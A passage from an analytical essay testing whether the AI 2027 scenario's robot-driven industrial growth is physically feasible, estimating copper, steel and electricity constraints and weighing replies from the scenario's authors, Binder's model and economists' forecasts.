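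This arrangement can't last beyond the early 2030s, because existing plants have room for a limited number of robots. By the earlier estimate, the world's industry has enough equipment for about 130 million, a number the robot stock would pass during 2032. If the robot economy could obtain only enough equipment for 50 million, it would run out of room in spring 2031. Even obtaining that much would take almost two-fifths of the world's industrial equipment away from its present uses, though running it around the clock could make up part of the lost output.

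### Doubling the whole industrial base

The wide account applies if mines, mills and power stations have to double every year along with the robots. Copper is the clearest test, because its committed supply is well documented and its mines take the longest to open. S&P Global's forecast implies that mines will produce about 26 million tonnes of copper in 2029 and 27 million in 2030.

The table shows the share of the world's mined copper that the robot economy would need under four sets of assumptions. In the first row, every robot needs new plant and mines produce only what companies have already planned. In the second, robots take over enough existing plant for 50 million of them. In the third, the world's copper output doubles every 18 months from the start of 2030. The last row makes both changes. In the first two rows, copper output stays at 27 million tonnes after 2030.

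| Assumptions | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plant new, planned mining only | 58% | 111% | 222% | 444% |
| Existing plant taken over first | 0% | 0% | 167% | 444% |
| All plant new, mining doubles every 18 months | 58% | 91% | 114% | 144% |
| Existing plant taken over, faster mining | 0% | 0% | 86% | 144% |

In the first row, copper would run short immediately. The robot economy would need 15 million tonnes in 2029, while the planned expansion since 2025 amounts to about 3 million. That would leave makers of cables, cars and buildings with 11 million tonnes of mined copper in 2029, less than half of what they use now, and none in 2030.

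In the other rows, the collision comes later but still happens. CMOC took eighteen months to double its Congolese copper output, from a base of about a hundredth of world output. For all mines to match that pace from 2030, companies would have to begin expanding them in 2028, the scenario's first year of superintelligence. Even then, the robot economy would need more copper in 2032 than the whole world mined.

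Steel supply would be little better. If steelworks also doubled their capacity every 18 months from 2030, robots would need almost exactly as much steel as the works could make in 2032. Electricity supply would fall further short, because growth in the robot stock in 2032 alone would require 1,600 gigawatts, while solar output that kept growing by 30 per cent a year would add about 460 gigawatts.

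On the schedule two years later, the percentages for 2029 and 2030 would apply roughly to 2031 and 2032. The delay would help only if miners used it to increase output.

Halving the supporting copper per robot would also delay the collision, to 2033. The last row would then show 43 per cent in 2031 and 72 per cent in 2032. The whole industrial base could keep doubling every year for about four years from the end of 2028, but only if mining worldwide grew as fast as the fastest expansion ever seen at a single company.

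### How the defenders of fast growth answer

Kokotajlo and colleagues have three replies to this kind of arithmetic. One is that a superintelligent AI would manage the work far better than people do. They cite a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Musk's team built Colossus, one of the world's largest data centres, in about a tenth of the usual time. They take the claim "with a massive grain of salt", and say that otherwise they would have projected much faster growth. The example supports them on assembly, but it is weaker evidence for heavy industry because Colossus relied on a building and turbines that already existed.

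They also point to trade with the human economy, which they expect to help most early on. This agrees with the calculations above, in which diverted supply lasts until about 2031.

Their third reply is about lead times. They expect the new factories to have made huge quantities of mining machines and solar panels, in anticipation of the demand, by the time the robot economy is as large as the human one. Planning ahead is the right answer to a long lead time, but the scenario leaves little time for it. Its superintelligence arrives in early 2028, and its robots need new plant by 2031 at the latest. To open in time, a mine would have to take three years or less from the first decision, with no obstruction from local people or courts.

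The part of the story that fits worst is early 2030, when the robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean. The authors say that growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which shortens the doubling time from twenty years to seven or eight months. At that pace, 10 million robots at the end of 2028 would become about 36 million by early 2030. If each robot and its share of industry needed 2,000 square metres of solar farm, the total would be roughly the area of the Republic of Ireland, or 0.02 per cent of the ocean.

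Covering just 1 per cent of the ocean in this way would take 1.8 billion robots. Their number would have to double every eight weeks, and their industry would contain nearly three times all the steel made since 1950. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention doubling times of weeks, and floating organisms that copy themselves across the sea, but only as things that might come eventually. Unless one of these arrives within two years of superintelligence, the date is several years too early.

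Binder's model of the transition supports the same conclusion. In the slowdown ending, new robots match human dexterity at most kinds of movement by May 2028. If machines can do every job from that point, his model has electricity supply first doubling four to six years later, between 2032 and early 2034. The next doubling takes about two years. Even with no construction lags, the first doubling comes in late 2030. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, all these dates are two years later.

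The calendar's robot stock fits this path better than the story's images do. Power for 180 million robots would be ready sometime after mid-2032, about when the stock reaches 160 million. Until then, the robots would have to rely on existing power plants and take electricity from other customers.

Binder's slow first doubling assumes present production methods. The leaner methods in *The AI Industrial Explosion* roughly double the eventual growth rate. If they also halved the length of the transition, electricity supply would first double in mid-2030. That date is optimistic, because construction lags wouldn't shrink in proportion. Replying to a commenter, Binder said he would expect somewhat faster growth in China, where production relies more on labour, though he could find no reliable Chinese data (*The AI Industrial Explosion*).

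AI Futures Project has since moved its dates back but barely changed its growth rates. According to a reader who quotes one of its footnotes, *AI 2040* has the world economy growing roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or doubling about every 16 months, even though governments in that plan have agreed to severe limits on robot production. Miners and power companies would have a few more years to prepare, but would then have to expand almost as fast.

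### What the critics dispute

Most published criticism of *AI 2027* concerns how soon AI could automate research. Few critics have tested its physical claims, and the sharpest doubts come from people who broadly share its outlook, such as Alexander, who is sceptical about the factory conversion. The highest rate that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030 is below the scenario's rate two years earlier. But their estimate leaves out AI-directed factories, so it doesn't contradict a scenario that depends on them.

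Economists usually expect much slower growth. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists forecasts such as two from 2023, in which AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to growth (Goldman Sachs) or 2.8 (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek). Added to ordinary growth of 2 per cent, the higher figure would double an economy in about 15 years. These forecasts mostly treat AI as a tool that makes workers more productive, while Binder's equations assume that it replaces them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether and when machines will be able to do all physical work.

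Energy analysts haven't addressed the scenario directly, but their forecasts are incompatible with it on the wide account. Even if solar output kept growing by 30 per cent a year, far faster than the IEA forecasts, the robot economy would need nearly all of the extra output in 2029.

Todd instead questions demand. If early robots work badly, which he thinks likely, fewer people will buy them, although warehouses can use machines clumsier than people. In some settings, institutions will insist that robots be safer than people, as they do with self-driving cars, and this could hold back sales for some more years. A strong public backlash could keep robots out of many uses altogether. Any of these would make the diverted-supply figures too high and weaken the case for opening mines early.

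Kokotajlo and colleagues cite *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) in support of fast growth. In this review, Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine objections to the idea, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. The questions they left open include physical bottlenecks.
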